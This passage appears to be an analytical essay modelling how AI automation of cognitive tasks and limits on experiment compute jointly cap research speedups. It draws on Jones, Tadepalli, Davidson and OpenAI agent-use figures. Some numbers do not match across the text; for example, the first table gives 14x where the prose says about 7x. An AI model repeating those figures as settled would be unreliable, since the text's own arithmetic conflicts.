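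The next table uses Jones's formula to show how the two kinds of progress combine. It assumes σ = 0.5, a machine share of a third, and a team whose machines already do half the tasks.

| Share of human tasks that machines take over | Machines as good as today | Machines ten times better | Infinitely good machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0x | 1.7x | 2.25x |
| 25% | 1.2x | 2.5x | 4x |
| 50% | 1.4x | 4.1x | 9x |
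| 90% | 2.0x | 14x | 225x |
| All | 2.25x | 22x | No limit |

Automating more tasks and improving the machines each speed up research only modestly on their own. Machines of today's quality would give a 2.25x speedup if they took over every human task. Infinitely good machines that took over no new tasks would, by coincidence, give the same speedup. With both, the speedup has no limit. In the table's intermediate cases, making machines ten times better speeds up research 1.7x if they take over no new tasks, and about 7x if they also take over 90% of the human tasks.

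Automating a larger share of tasks can make up for smaller improvements in AI more easily than the reverse. For a tenfold speedup, AI has to become roughly 100 times better if it takes over 60% of the human tasks, about 10 times better if it takes over 80%, and four or five times better if it takes over all of them. If it takes over less than about half, no improvement is enough.

Jones shows that if machines cost as much per unit of work as people do, their share of the budget equals their share of the tasks, and even automating every task doesn't change research speed. An AI agent that takes over a researcher's job at the same cost doesn't speed up research at first, but it does later if its price falls or its work improves.

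Jones and Tonetti find this pattern in economic history. In their model, a firm switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes afterwards, because productivity at the task then grows as fast as machines improve. They estimate that across the sectors they studied, machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks.

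Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if American business had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving on the tasks they already did. About 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (the part of output growth that more workers and machines don't explain) up to 2023 would have disappeared. If the measurement is right, this is strong support for breadth. But they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out when each task was automated, a step they call "heroic", and they label their numbers preliminary. The paper is also about producing goods and services, where machines had decades to spread, so we can't tell from it how fast they would spread through AI research.

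Many forecasters take seriously the possibility that an AI could become much better than any human at choosing research directions. In Tadepalli's model, this raises the output of one task, and the other tasks limit how much that helps. People who put a lot of weight on research taste would object that a better choice of direction makes all the other work more valuable, including the experiments. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out an intelligence explosion driven by superhuman taste, so its ceilings are not evidence against that scenario.

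### Where Amdahl's law fits in

Jones's formula contains Amdahl's law. Set σ to 0, so that tasks can't substitute for each other at all, and let machines take over no new tasks. The speedup becomes

speedup = 1/((1−s) + s/m)

This is Amdahl's formula with a share of spending in place of a share of time. The two shares are equal if every hour costs the same. With σ = 0, the ceiling also matches. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is 10x, the same as Amdahl's law gives for a step that takes 90% of the time.

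Jones instead treats Amdahl's law as the case θ = −1 (σ = 0.5), because it combines the speeds of the parts as a weighted harmonic mean. The law does combine speeds that way, but θ describes how the amounts of work on different tasks combine. The harmonic mean arises because the slow step takes up a larger share of the total time as the other steps speed up. In the four-step project from the previous section, the share of time spent on experiments rose from 40% to 73%.

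The mean is harmonic when σ is 0.5 if the hours on each task stay fixed, or when σ is 0 if hours move to wherever the work is slowest. Jones's index of machine productivity allows hours to move. It averages the machines' productivity at different tasks using the exponent θ/(1−θ), which equals σ−1, so when σ is 0 the exponent is −1 and the average is a harmonic mean. Jones and Tonetti arrive at the same exponent.

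An example with two tasks, each taking half of the hours, makes the difference visible. AI makes one of them ten times as productive.

| | Hours stay on the same tasks | Hours move to the slow task |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 1.0x (ceiling 1x) | 1.8x (ceiling 2x) |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.8x (ceiling 2x) | 2.3x (ceiling 4x) |

Amdahl's law corresponds to the top right cell, and Jones's remark to the bottom left one. Both cells have the same number, which is probably why the law and the remark are easy to confuse. But Jones's budget model always allows hours to be reallocated, so it belongs in the right-hand column, where θ = −1 gives 2.3x.

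Because of this mix-up, anyone who picks θ = −1 to match Amdahl's law and then uses Jones's formula will get larger speedups than the law implies. The formula gives 2.25x, 4x and 225x for his three examples. With σ = 0, the value that reproduces Amdahl's law in that formula, the same examples give 1.5x, 2x and 15x. Jones's numbers don't rest on the remark about Amdahl, because he also bases θ = −1 on an estimate he made with Mohammad Ahmadpoor from the work of research teams in hundreds of fields. They do depend on the team being able to shift its hours and money to whatever is slowest, which an AI company can do much more easily with people than with a fixed stock of computers.

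## Experiments as tasks that thinking cannot replace

In the models so far, a task limits research because only people can do it, and it stops limiting research once AI can do it and there is enough AI labour. Automation can't remove the limit that experiments impose in this way, because computers already run them. A company can run more experiments only by adding computers or reducing the compute each one needs. Tadepalli leaves experiments out, so his ceilings describe a company that has all the experiment compute it can use.

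### A model with three inputs

The simplest way to include experiments is to put them on the same line of tasks as everything else. They take up a share s of the line, and the cognitive tasks take up the other 1−s. Let E be the amount of experiments and T the amount of cognitive work, both measured against where the company starts. Research speed is then

R = [s·E^θ + (1−s)·T^θ]^(1/θ)

This is the earlier two-input formula with s in place of one half. At the starting point, running 1% more experiments raises R by s percent, and doing 1% more cognitive work raises it by 1−s percent. If the company spent anything other than a share s of its research budget on experiments and 1−s on cognitive work, it could get more research by moving money from one to the other. So for a company that spends sensibly, s is the share of the research budget that goes to experiments.

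Now keep the stock of experiment compute fixed, so that E stays at 1, and let AI raise the amount of cognitive work k-fold. With θ written out as (σ−1)/σ, the formula becomes

speed = [s + (1−s)·k^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Dividing the experiments' part of the bracket by the whole bracket gives their new share:

share = s / [s + (1−s)·k^((σ−1)/σ)]

The experiment share is the share of total cost that would go to experiments if the company paid for each input what an extra unit of it is worth. It is based on value instead of actual spending because the company isn't buying more computers here. It is also the percentage by which research speeds up if the company gets 1% more experiments.

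Suppose experiments start with half the budget, σ is 0.5, and AI multiplies cognitive work by ten. Research then goes 1.8 times as fast, as in the earlier two-input example, and the experiments' share of the budget rises from 50% to 91%. Another tenfold increase would raise the speed only to 1.98 times the original, and no further increase in cognitive work could raise it past 2 times.

Tadepalli's formula gives the increase k from the people L and the AI labour X, so the full model has three inputs. The next table is for a company with AI labour equivalent to 900 times its staff, as in the earlier tables. Experiments have a starting share of one half, and σ is 0.5 throughout.

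| Share of cognitive tasks AI can do | Increase in cognitive work | Research speed | Experiments' new share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0x | 1.60x | 80% |
| 90% | 92x | 1.98x | 98.9% |
| 99% | 841x | 2.00x | 99.9% |

Without experiments in the model, automating 99% of the tasks instead of 90% makes this company about nine times as productive. Adding experiments reduces that gain to 1%. Automating the last cognitive tasks therefore does little for a company unless it has plenty of experiment compute.

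This version assumes that thinking is as poor a substitute for experiments as one cognitive task is for another, which needn't be true. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid the assumption by not committing to a formula. They treat experiment compute as a separate input from human labour, AI capabilities and the inference compute that AI runs on, and ask how much a 1% increase in each would raise the rate of algorithmic improvement. They similarly conclude that if experiment compute and AI capabilities are strong complements, improving AI speeds up research less and less.

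### Why the ceiling is lower than for people

As k grows without limit, research speed approaches

ceiling = s^(−σ/(1−σ))

With s and σ both at 0.5, this ceiling is 2x. It was 4x in the model with only people and AI, although AI can do only half of the tasks in both cases.

The difference arises because people whose tasks AI takes over can move to the remaining ones, while automated coding frees no computers, since they were already running experiments. For the same stuck share s, the ceiling with people who can switch tasks is always 1/s times as high as the ceiling with experiments. If a tenth of the tasks are stuck and σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 100x with people who can switch tasks and 10x with either experiments or people who can't switch.

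The company could get the higher ceiling back by spending on computers what it no longer spends on salaries. If cognitive work were free and the whole budget went to experiments, it would run 1/s times as many, where s is the share of the budget that experiments took before. But adding computers takes time and requires someone willing to sell or rent them. The assumption of a fixed stock of computers therefore describes the next few months better than the next five years.

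A further difference is that the human share of tasks shrinks as AI gets better, whereas s is a property of the research and doesn't fall when AI learns a new skill. The ceiling therefore depends heavily on where s starts:

| Starting share of experiments | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4x | 32x | 1,024x |
| 50% | 2x | 5.7x | 32x |
| 75% | 1.3x | 2.1x | 4.2x |

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, uses the numbers in the middle row in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). He presents them as the best argument against his own view that AI could dramatically speed up its own development without new hardware. He weights researchers and compute equally because companies pay top researchers very high salaries while researchers keep asking for more compute, which suggests that both are in short supply.

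He then rejects most of the row because, after talking to AI researchers about what a company could do with unlimited thinking, he finds any ceiling below 10x implausible. Nobody has been in that situation, so his intuition is weak evidence. His objection to extrapolation is stronger. Economists estimate σ from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while a forecast about millions of AI researchers applies the same formula across several orders of magnitude.

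Outsiders can't determine s precisely either. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of several AI companies, but for Anthropic it couldn't separate staff from other costs. One commenter on Davidson's essay objected that salaries weren't that high, which would put s above one half and the ceiling below his figures. Another replied that Meta's pay had since come within a factor of ten of its spending on compute. Even then, s could still be around 90%, which at σ = 0.71 gives a ceiling of 1.3x.

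### Where research compute goes

There is better evidence on how companies divide their research compute between experiments and final training runs. Epoch AI estimated this split for OpenAI in 2024, using figures that the company had shown to investors and that journalists later reported. Those figures were $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute and $5 billion in total.

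It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for OpenAI's released models. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. All the final runs together cost roughly $500 million, or about 10% of the total. The other 90% went mostly to experiments.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their accounts when they went public in January 2026.

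| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share is uncertain because about 40% of its estimated final-run spending went to a video model whose training compute Denain and Wu had to guess. Without that model, the share is about 12%. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend less on experiments, since those companies can copy what worked elsewhere. MiniMax may fit this pattern and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to tell whether it holds.

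The 90% figure overestimates the share of computing that goes into experiments. It includes generating synthetic training data with a finished model and training models that the company never released. It is also a share of spending, not of calculations. A dollar spent on experiments buys fewer calculations than a dollar spent on final training, because failed jobs, debugging and waiting make experiments use chips less efficiently.

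Even so, companies evidently find experiments worth several times what they spend on final runs. This supports a large s but is weak evidence about σ, since a company would also spend heavily on experiments if thinking could replace them at a higher cost.

### Are experiments getting cheaper?

The model has so far measured experiments by the computer time they use. Davidson thinks this is the wrong unit, because researchers need results, and the number of results depends on algorithms as well as computers. If a better algorithm lets a company train an AI model of a given ability with half the compute, the same computers can run twice as many experiments on AI models of that ability. AI that improves algorithms would then increase both inputs, the thinking and the number of experiments, without new chips.

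In the formula, E now rises with a, the efficiency of the company's algorithms relative to the start, instead of staying at 1. The ceiling on research speed would then be a times as high as before. With s and σ at 0.5, it starts at 2x, reaches 4x once algorithms are twice as efficient, and reaches 20x once they are ten times as efficient.

Davidson raises the obvious objection himself. Perhaps researchers learn little from experiments on models of a fixed ability, because what they need to know is whether an idea works at the size of the next big model. In that case the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the largest training runs. He later defined one as a run that uses 1% of the compute of a frontier training run, which gives

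E = 100·C_t/C_f

where C_t is the company's total compute and C_f is the compute of its frontier run.

Better algorithms don't change this number. A company that makes training twice as efficient normally uses the gain to train a better model with the same compute, so an experiment at 1% of that size takes as much compute as before. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use nearly the same formula and explain that efficiency gains cancel out because they increase effective research compute and effective training compute by the same proportion.

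Whitfill and Wu add a factor x for how far researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If a run at a thousandth of frontier size is as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000. A large but constant x doesn't raise the ceiling on how much faster research can get, because the company already had it at the start. To raise the ceiling, x would have to keep growing, for example because AI gets better at predicting large runs from small ones.

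The two positions are the ends of a range. The next table shows research speed with 100 times the cognitive work, s = 0.5 and σ = 0.5. The middle column assumes that the number of informative experiments grows with the square root of algorithmic efficiency, so doubling that number requires algorithms to become four times as efficient.

| Gain in algorithmic efficiency | Small experiments stay as informative as ever | In between | Only near-frontier experiments count |
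|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2.0x |
| 2x | 3.9x | 2.8x | 2.0x |
| 10x | 18x | 6.1x | 2.0x |

The two extremes agree at the start, but differ by a factor of two after efficiency doubles and by a factor of nine after a tenfold gain. The middle column matters because neither extreme is very likely to be exactly right.

### What small experiments miss

The case for near-frontier experiments rests on evidence that some algorithms' benefits appear only at large scale. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce this gain by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period. The innovations they tested explained a gain of less than 10x, and adding others from the literature brought the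 total to less than 100x. They attribute much of the gap to algorithms whose advantage grows with compute.

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a clear example of an algorithm whose advantage grows with scale. It replaced an older design called the LSTM. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute to match a transformer in runs of around 10^15 calculations, and 28 times as much at 10^17. At the size of the runs researchers used to introduce the transformer in 2017, the extrapolated figure is 91 times. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, published in 2022, makes almost no difference at 10^20 calculations but gives a gain of ten times or more at frontier scale.

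In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) call such innovations compute-dependent, and those that help at any size compute-independent. A 2025 Epoch AI essay on the same distinction reports that compute-dependent innovations brought little benefit in small tests, or even made models worse. A company that relied on small experiments would therefore discard some of its best ideas.

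But researchers can sometimes use small experiments to find ideas that help at large scale. A team that ran the transformer at 10^15 and 10^17 calculations would have seen its lead grow from 6x to 28x, and could have estimated its lead at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their 91x from smaller runs in the same way. The 2022 rule is a harder case, because researchers testing it at 10^20 calculations would have found nothing to extrapolate. Advances made at one scale often still work at much larger ones, which is why companies still use transformers. Some don't, and Whitfill and Wu note that an algorithm that was good for GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4.

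Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute mixed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* because researchers may learn little about frontier models from small experiments, but can already extrapolate some results from very small runs and might learn to do it better.

### The past decade as a test

Davidson's main reply to the near-frontier objection is an argument from history. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that the world could run has fallen a lot. Algorithmic progress did not slow down, as it should have if such experiments were the bottleneck.

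One commenter on Davidson's essay answered that the number of experiments may not have fallen inside any one company. A company that used to spend $1 million on a model and now spends $100 million can still run 500 experiments at 0.1% of full size for half the cost of a training run. Each experiment costs a hundred times as much, but the budget has grown by the same factor. Davidson replied that companies had probably scaled up their largest runs faster than their total compute, but said he wasn't confident.

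The OpenAI estimate gives the commenter some support. If the company spent nine times as much on other research compute as on final runs, it could have run about 900 experiments, each costing 1% as much as all the final runs combined. Whitfill and Wu would get 33, because they take research compute to be a third of training compute, based on reported OpenAI spending of $1 billion on research and $3 billion on training. Epoch AI's work suggests that most of the $3 billion didn't pay for final runs of released models.

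More recently the ratio may have moved in the researchers' favour. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI did not raise training compute about a hundredfold for GPT-5, as it had for earlier generations, which left more compute available relative to the size of training runs. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. OpenAI will be able to run more near-frontier experiments only if its frontier training runs grow less than threefold over the same period.

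A bigger weakness in Davidson's reply is that near-frontier experiments were not the only input that changed. He guesses that the cognitive work going into AI research grew about a hundredfold over the decade, or perhaps tenfold after allowing for less able recruits and duplicated effort. With a tenfold increase, equal starting shares and σ = 0.71, the formula gives 2.4 times as much research effort even if the number of near-frontier experiments didn't grow at all. If the number halved, effort would still rise by almost half. A decade without a visible slowdown is therefore compatible with experiments being an important bottleneck, as long as other inputs also mattered.

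Chan and colleagues point out that software and computing power grew together over those ten years, so estimates may credit better algorithms with gains that only rising compute made possible. The transformer, for example, had only a small advantage over the LSTM at the compute levels of earlier years. We can't learn from history how fast algorithms would improve in a company that stopped buying chips, because no leading company stopped.

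Davidson accepts part of this in the discussion below his essay. Another commenter argued that the compute available for AI experiments grew by around eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while human labour grew by three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become a hard bottleneck long ago, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on ever cheaper chips. Davidson found this a compelling objection to a model that uses raw compute, but he thinks it is much weaker against one that uses near-frontier experiments, because their number hasn't grown by orders of magnitude and companies have to spend more on compute every year just to keep it constant. The choice of input also strongly affects statistical estimates of σ. Whitfill and Wu found that the same company dataset pointed to easy substitution when they used raw compute and almost none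 when they used near-frontier experiments.

A thought experiment by the same commenter weighs against the near-frontier model. In it, a company has OpenAI's computers, but its staff think ten times more slowly and are no better than OpenAI's median employee. If near-frontier experiments were a strict complement to thinking, this company would have no use for more compute, since it couldn't keep its existing computers busy. Davidson doubts that, because the slow researchers could still use extra machines to run everything at full size or to search automatically through many model designs. He considers this the best argument against the near-frontier model, though not a decisive one.

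Companies could narrow the dispute by checking their existing records for how often a result from a run at a thousandth of frontier size held up in the full-size model, and whether that rate is improving. None of the spending estimates break experiments down by size. Cunningham and colleagues say that even the split of research spending among people, data, experiments and inference is one of the biggest unknowns that AI companies could clear up.

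## Dividing compute between AI researchers and experiments

The ceilings in the previous section apply to a company whose cognitive work uses no compute. In reality, AI researchers run on chips that could be running experiments, so adding AI researchers means running fewer experiments. Tadepalli leaves this trade-off to future research, but the best division of compute follows from the formulas already introduced.

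### The best split

Suppose a company has a fixed stock of research compute Z. It uses a fraction i of it for inference and the rest for experiments. Each unit of inference compute produces ν units of cognitive work, so ν measures how efficient the AI researchers are. A share a of the research tasks is cognitive, and the remaining 1−a are experiments. For now, AI does all the cognitive tasks. Research output then has the same form as in Tadepalli's model:

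R = [a^(1/σ)·(νiZ)^θ + (1−a)^(1/σ)·((1−i)Z)^θ]^(1/θ)

The company has the best split when one more unit of compute would add as much to R in inference as in experiments. Differentiating both terms and cancelling what they have in common gives

a^(1/σ)·ν^θ·i^(−1/σ) = (1−a)^(1/σ)·(1−i)^(−1/σ)

Raising both sides to the power σ and rearranging, with σθ = σ−1, gives

i/(1−i) = (a/(1−a))·ν^(σ−1)

When tasks are complements, the exponent σ−1 is negative, so AI researchers should get a smaller share of the compute as they become more efficient. Suppose a = 0.5, σ = 0.5, and AI researchers become ten times as efficient. The company does better to cut inference from 50% of its compute to 24%, which gives it about five times as much thinking and 1.5 times as many experiments. Leaving the split unchanged would give it ten times as much thinking but no more experiments to use it on.

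| Efficiency of AI researchers, ν | Best share for inference | Research speed with the best split | Research speed with the split frozen at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0x | 1.0x |
| 10 | 24% | 2.3x | 1.8x |
| 100 | 9% | 3.3x | 2.0x |
| 1,000 | 3% | 3.8x | 2.0x |
| Unlimited | 0% | 4x | 2x |

The limit is 2x if the number of experiments is fixed. With reallocation it is 4x, because thinking eventually needs almost no chips and the company can run twice as many experiments. But the company can only reallocate chips that inference was using. If people did nearly all the thinking at the start and inference used 2% of the compute, giving that 2% to experiments would barely raise the limit above 2x.

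Companies seem able to move research compute quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the workloads it analysed, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% within a week, and other models took up about 85% of that lost compute. This compute moved between models but stayed within training and experiments, and moving it between inference and experiments may be harder.

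The result also depends on σ being below 1. At σ = 1, the best split doesn't depend on how efficient AI researchers are, and above 1, more efficient AI researchers should get a larger share. At σ = 2, a tenfold gain in efficiency would raise the best share for inference from 50% to 91%. Whitfill and Wu's results for σ conflict, so they don't establish even whether that share should rise or fall.

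### Automating more tasks raises the demand for inference

Now suppose AI can do only a share α of the cognitive tasks and people do the others. The human work doesn't depend on how the company divides its chips, so it drops out of the calculation. What matters is the ratio of AI tasks to experiments. If experiments make up half of all tasks, the best split becomes

i/(1−i) = α·ν^(σ−1)

α and ν have opposite effects on the best share of compute for inference. Each task that AI takes over uses chips that a human researcher did not need, which raises the demand for inference. The next table gives the best share for inference at σ = 0.5, assuming AI labour is plentiful enough that people do none of the automated tasks.

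| Share of cognitive tasks AI can do | ν = 1 | ν = 10 | ν = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% | 14% | 5% |
| 100% | 50% | 24% | 9% |

At σ = 0.5, if the automated share of tasks doubles, the best split of compute stays the same only if AI researchers also become four times as efficient. Tadepalli's baseline estimate is that AI's efficiency on a fixed task grows about 2.5x a year. This lowers the best ratio of inference to experiments by 37% a year, so the automated share would have to grow by 58% a year to offset it. That is possible for a few years if AI starts with 10% of the tasks, but impossible if it already does 70%. Because efficiency can keep growing after the automated share reaches its limit of 100%, the demand for inference should rise while automation spreads and fall later if tasks are complements, unless AI research keeps acquiring new cognitive tasks.

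If a company doesn't give its AI researchers more chips as they learn new tasks, a fixed amount of AI labour X has to cover more tasks, so each task gets less. Tadepalli calls this dilution. In his formula, at σ = 0.5, doubling the automated share has the same effect on the AI term as cutting X to a quarter.

Suppose for now that research requires no experiments, and that a company has AI labour equivalent to ten times its staff. When AI can do 45% of the tasks, people are the bottleneck, so 1% more AI labour raises research output by only 0.06%. When AI can do 90% of them, output is about 3.5 times as high and the bottleneck is the inference compute needed to run the AI, so 1% more AI labour raises output by 0.89%.

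Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers. Without these gains, the AI workforce stays the same size, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find, no matter how many tasks AI can do. A company that divides its compute between AI researchers and experiments can also enlarge the AI workforce by taking chips from experiments, but this helps only until the lost experiments would have contributed more to progress than the added thinking does.

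### Whether AI researchers are worth their chips

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, written in early 2025, argues that an AI company would at first run no AI researchers. Compute for experiments limits progress, so an AI researcher is worth running only if it contributes more than the experiments it displaces. The company would use none of its ideas if they were 90% as good as those of the best human researchers, but should start using them once some were 105% as good. The essay applies the same reasoning to people and suggests that companies may do best by concentrating compute on a few very talented researchers.

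The essay's main evidence is a remark by Sholto Douglas, then at Google DeepMind, that the company's Gemini programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". Taken literally, this means 1% more compute speeds up research by about 0.7%. The essay also guesses that about 60% of an AI company's compute serves customers and only about 10% goes to experiments, with most of the rest used for training the next model. That guess fits poorly with Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs account for less than half of research spending.

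The model gives a different condition for running the first AI researcher. Suppose people do all the thinking and experiments have a share of 0.5, so that losing 1% of them slows research by 0.5%. Moving 1% of the compute from experiments to inference then speeds up research if it adds more than 1% to the thinking, which it does if AI researchers running on all the company's chips would do more thinking than its staff. They would have to do 2.3 times as much as the staff if experiments had Douglas's share of 0.7, and nine times as much if the share were 0.9. Forethought's scenario, in which digital copies do 900 times as much thinking as the staff, would easily meet all three conditions, although Forethought doesn't say how many chips the copies would use.

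By this test, an AI whose work is worth 90% of a person's is still worth running if it uses few enough chips. The next table assumes that AI can do every cognitive task alongside the staff, with σ = 0.5 and an initial experiment share of one half.

| Thinking the AI could do with all the company's chips, relative to its staff | Best share for inference |
|---|---|
| 1x or less | 0% |
| 1.1x | 2% |
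| 2x | 12% |
| 6x | 17% |
| 25x | 13% |
| 100x | 8% |
| 900x | 3% |

Inference Magazine's claim holds for companies in the top row. In the rows below, the best share of compute for AI researchers rises quickly and then slowly falls, as the researchers become so efficient that a few chips provide all the research labor the experiments can use.

Extra thinking of the usual quality can be useful even when researchers already have more ideas than they can test. The essay's defenders could reply that it is worthless in that case and that the model misses this, and Douglas does say that researchers have long lists of ideas they want to try. But an AI idea only has to be better than the weakest idea that the company would otherwise test. Suppose the staff propose 20 ideas a month, with values spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the company can test ten. It tests the best ten, which have an average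 value of about 75. If an AI proposes another 20, with values spread evenly from 0 to 90, the best ten of all 40 have an average value of about 83, and roughly four of them come from the AI. In this example, the AI is worth running as long as it uses no more than about a tenth of the experiment compute.

This example assumes that someone can tell good ideas from bad ones before testing them. If nobody could, the company would test ideas at random, and adding the AI's ideas would lower the average value of the ideas tested from 50 to 47.5. Inference Magazine acknowledges that it would be very hard to know when an AI's ideas had become better than a researcher's. So the argument holds if experiments are the only bottleneck and nobody can rank ideas, a narrower case than its 90% rule suggests.

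The rule also applies only to ideas, while AI companies mostly use AI for other work. The Argentine news site Infobae reports in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the core ideas they identified behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI's September figures show that high-level planning was a very small share of what its agents wrote, even as researchers used them more and more. The company evidently thinks that using agents for coding, troubleshooting and monitoring training runs is worth the chips.

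### The hundredfold increase at OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) reported that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold over the previous six months, while the number of tokens (pieces of text that a model processes) used by agents inside the company had grown about 22-fold. OpenAI didn't say how large the share had become, and it noted that these figures don't measure research progress on their own.

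The figure still means that coding inference took at most 1% of OpenAI's research compute in early 2026, because its share can't have grown past 100%. If the share reached 10% in July, it started at 0.1%.

More efficient AI can't explain the increase if tasks are complements, because it lowers the optimal share of compute for inference. Even if tasks substitute easily (σ = 2), the ratio of inference to experiments would have grown 100-fold only if the agents had become about 100 times as efficient in six months. Automating more tasks does raise the ratio, but the automated share would also have had to grow about 100-fold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), a second report in the same series, suggests much slower growth. Its agents' estimated success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and OpenAI warns that researchers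 may also have changed which tasks they delegate.

Most of the increase therefore probably came from a company moving from almost no use of agents towards the amount worth using. In the table above, the best share for inference near the break-even point grows from 0.1% to 10% when AI researchers become only about 1.7 times as efficient. Researchers also needed time to change how they work, so the actual share may have been below the best one for a while. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the median member of its research department produced 56 times as many tokens with Codex in June 2026 as in November 2025, compared with 27 times in engineering and 13 times in the legal department. These increases fit this reading because they suggest that agents were spreading through the whole company at once.

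The missing level matters because a hundredfold increase to 1% would have displaced hardly any of OpenAI's experiments, while one to 30% would have displaced almost a third of them. In a survey in OpenAI's November report, the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep frontier coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. This suggests that researchers would consider agents worth having if they used less than about 30% of a team's compute.

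The two answers also imply a value for the experiments' share. If a team could lose 40% of its people and still break even, agents multiply each person's thinking by about 1.7. For a 30% loss of compute to cancel the same gain, experiments must have a share of about 48% at σ = 0.5, or 59% at σ = 1. These values are close to the one half that Davidson assumed. With the 48% share, agents would speed up research by 1.26x, before counting the compute they use. But the question was hypothetical, and only 101 people answered it, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

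Spending figures allow a guess at the share of research compute that goes to AI agents. In October the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of agent time a day at the prices the company charges customers, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. The average was therefore at least about $3,300. Over 250 working days, that is more than $800 million a year for every thousand researchers, or nearly 2% of OpenAI's roughly $50 billion compute budget for 2026. The share of research compute would be larger, because research gets only part of that budget, but running the agents presumably costs OpenAI less than it charges customers, which would make the share smaller. A share of a few percent is plausible, but the figures don't rule out a much larger one.

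OpenAI's use of coding agents can't keep growing at its recent rate for long. Emberson's Epoch AI analysis, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measures that use at list prices. If coding agents' share of research compute also doubled every month, it would go from 3% to 96% in five months. Experiments don't seem to have suffered yet, since OpenAI reported in September that experiments per active experimenter were at their highest level since it began counting in January 2025. But its total compute had also grown a lot, and the count doesn't account for the size of the experiments.

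Once agent use settles down, outsiders could use a few published figures to estimate how strongly thinking and experiments depend on each other, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose a company spends 20% of its research compute on inference, and its agents then become four times as efficient without taking on new tasks. If the company cuts the share to 11%, σ is about 0.5. If it keeps the share at 20%, σ is 1, and if it raises the share, σ is above 1. The estimate is only as good as the company's judgement of the best split. Outsiders can't currently make this estimate because OpenAI has published how fast the share grew but not the share itself.

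## Nested models of ideas, code and compute

Using one σ for all of research assumes that coding can replace computer time exactly as easily as it can replace good ideas. Economists can drop this assumption by nesting, which means combining some inputs into an intermediate product, such as completed experiments, and then combining that product with the remaining inputs, with a separate σ at each level. The earlier model with people, AI labour and experiments was nested, because people and AI labour first produced cognitive work, but σ was 0.5 at both levels.

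### The same speedup in flat and nested models

Suppose a company's research needs ideas I, code C and experiment compute E. Each takes a third of the budget, and all start at 1. A flat model puts them side by side:

R = (⅓·I^θ + ⅓·C^θ + ⅓·E^θ)^(1/θ)

A nested model first turns code and compute into completed experiments Q, and then combines those with ideas:

Q = (½·C^θ₁ + ½·E^θ₁)^(1/θ₁)

R = (⅓·I^θ₂ + ⅔·Q^θ₂)^(1/θ₂)

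If θ₁ and θ₂ are equal, the nested formulas reduce to the flat one. In the next example, AI writes ten times as much code while ideas and compute stay the same.

| How the inputs combine | Research speed with 10 times the code | Ceiling with unlimited code | Gain from 1% more compute after the tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, σ = 0.5 | 1.43x | 1.5x | 0.48% |
| Code and compute make experiments (σ = 1), then ideas (σ = 0.5) | 1.84x | 3x | 0.19% |
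| Code and compute make experiments (σ = 0.25), then ideas (σ = 0.5) | 1.16x | 1.16x | 0.61% |
| Ideas and code make thinking (σ = 1), then compute (σ = 0.5) | 1.84x | 3x | 0.61% |

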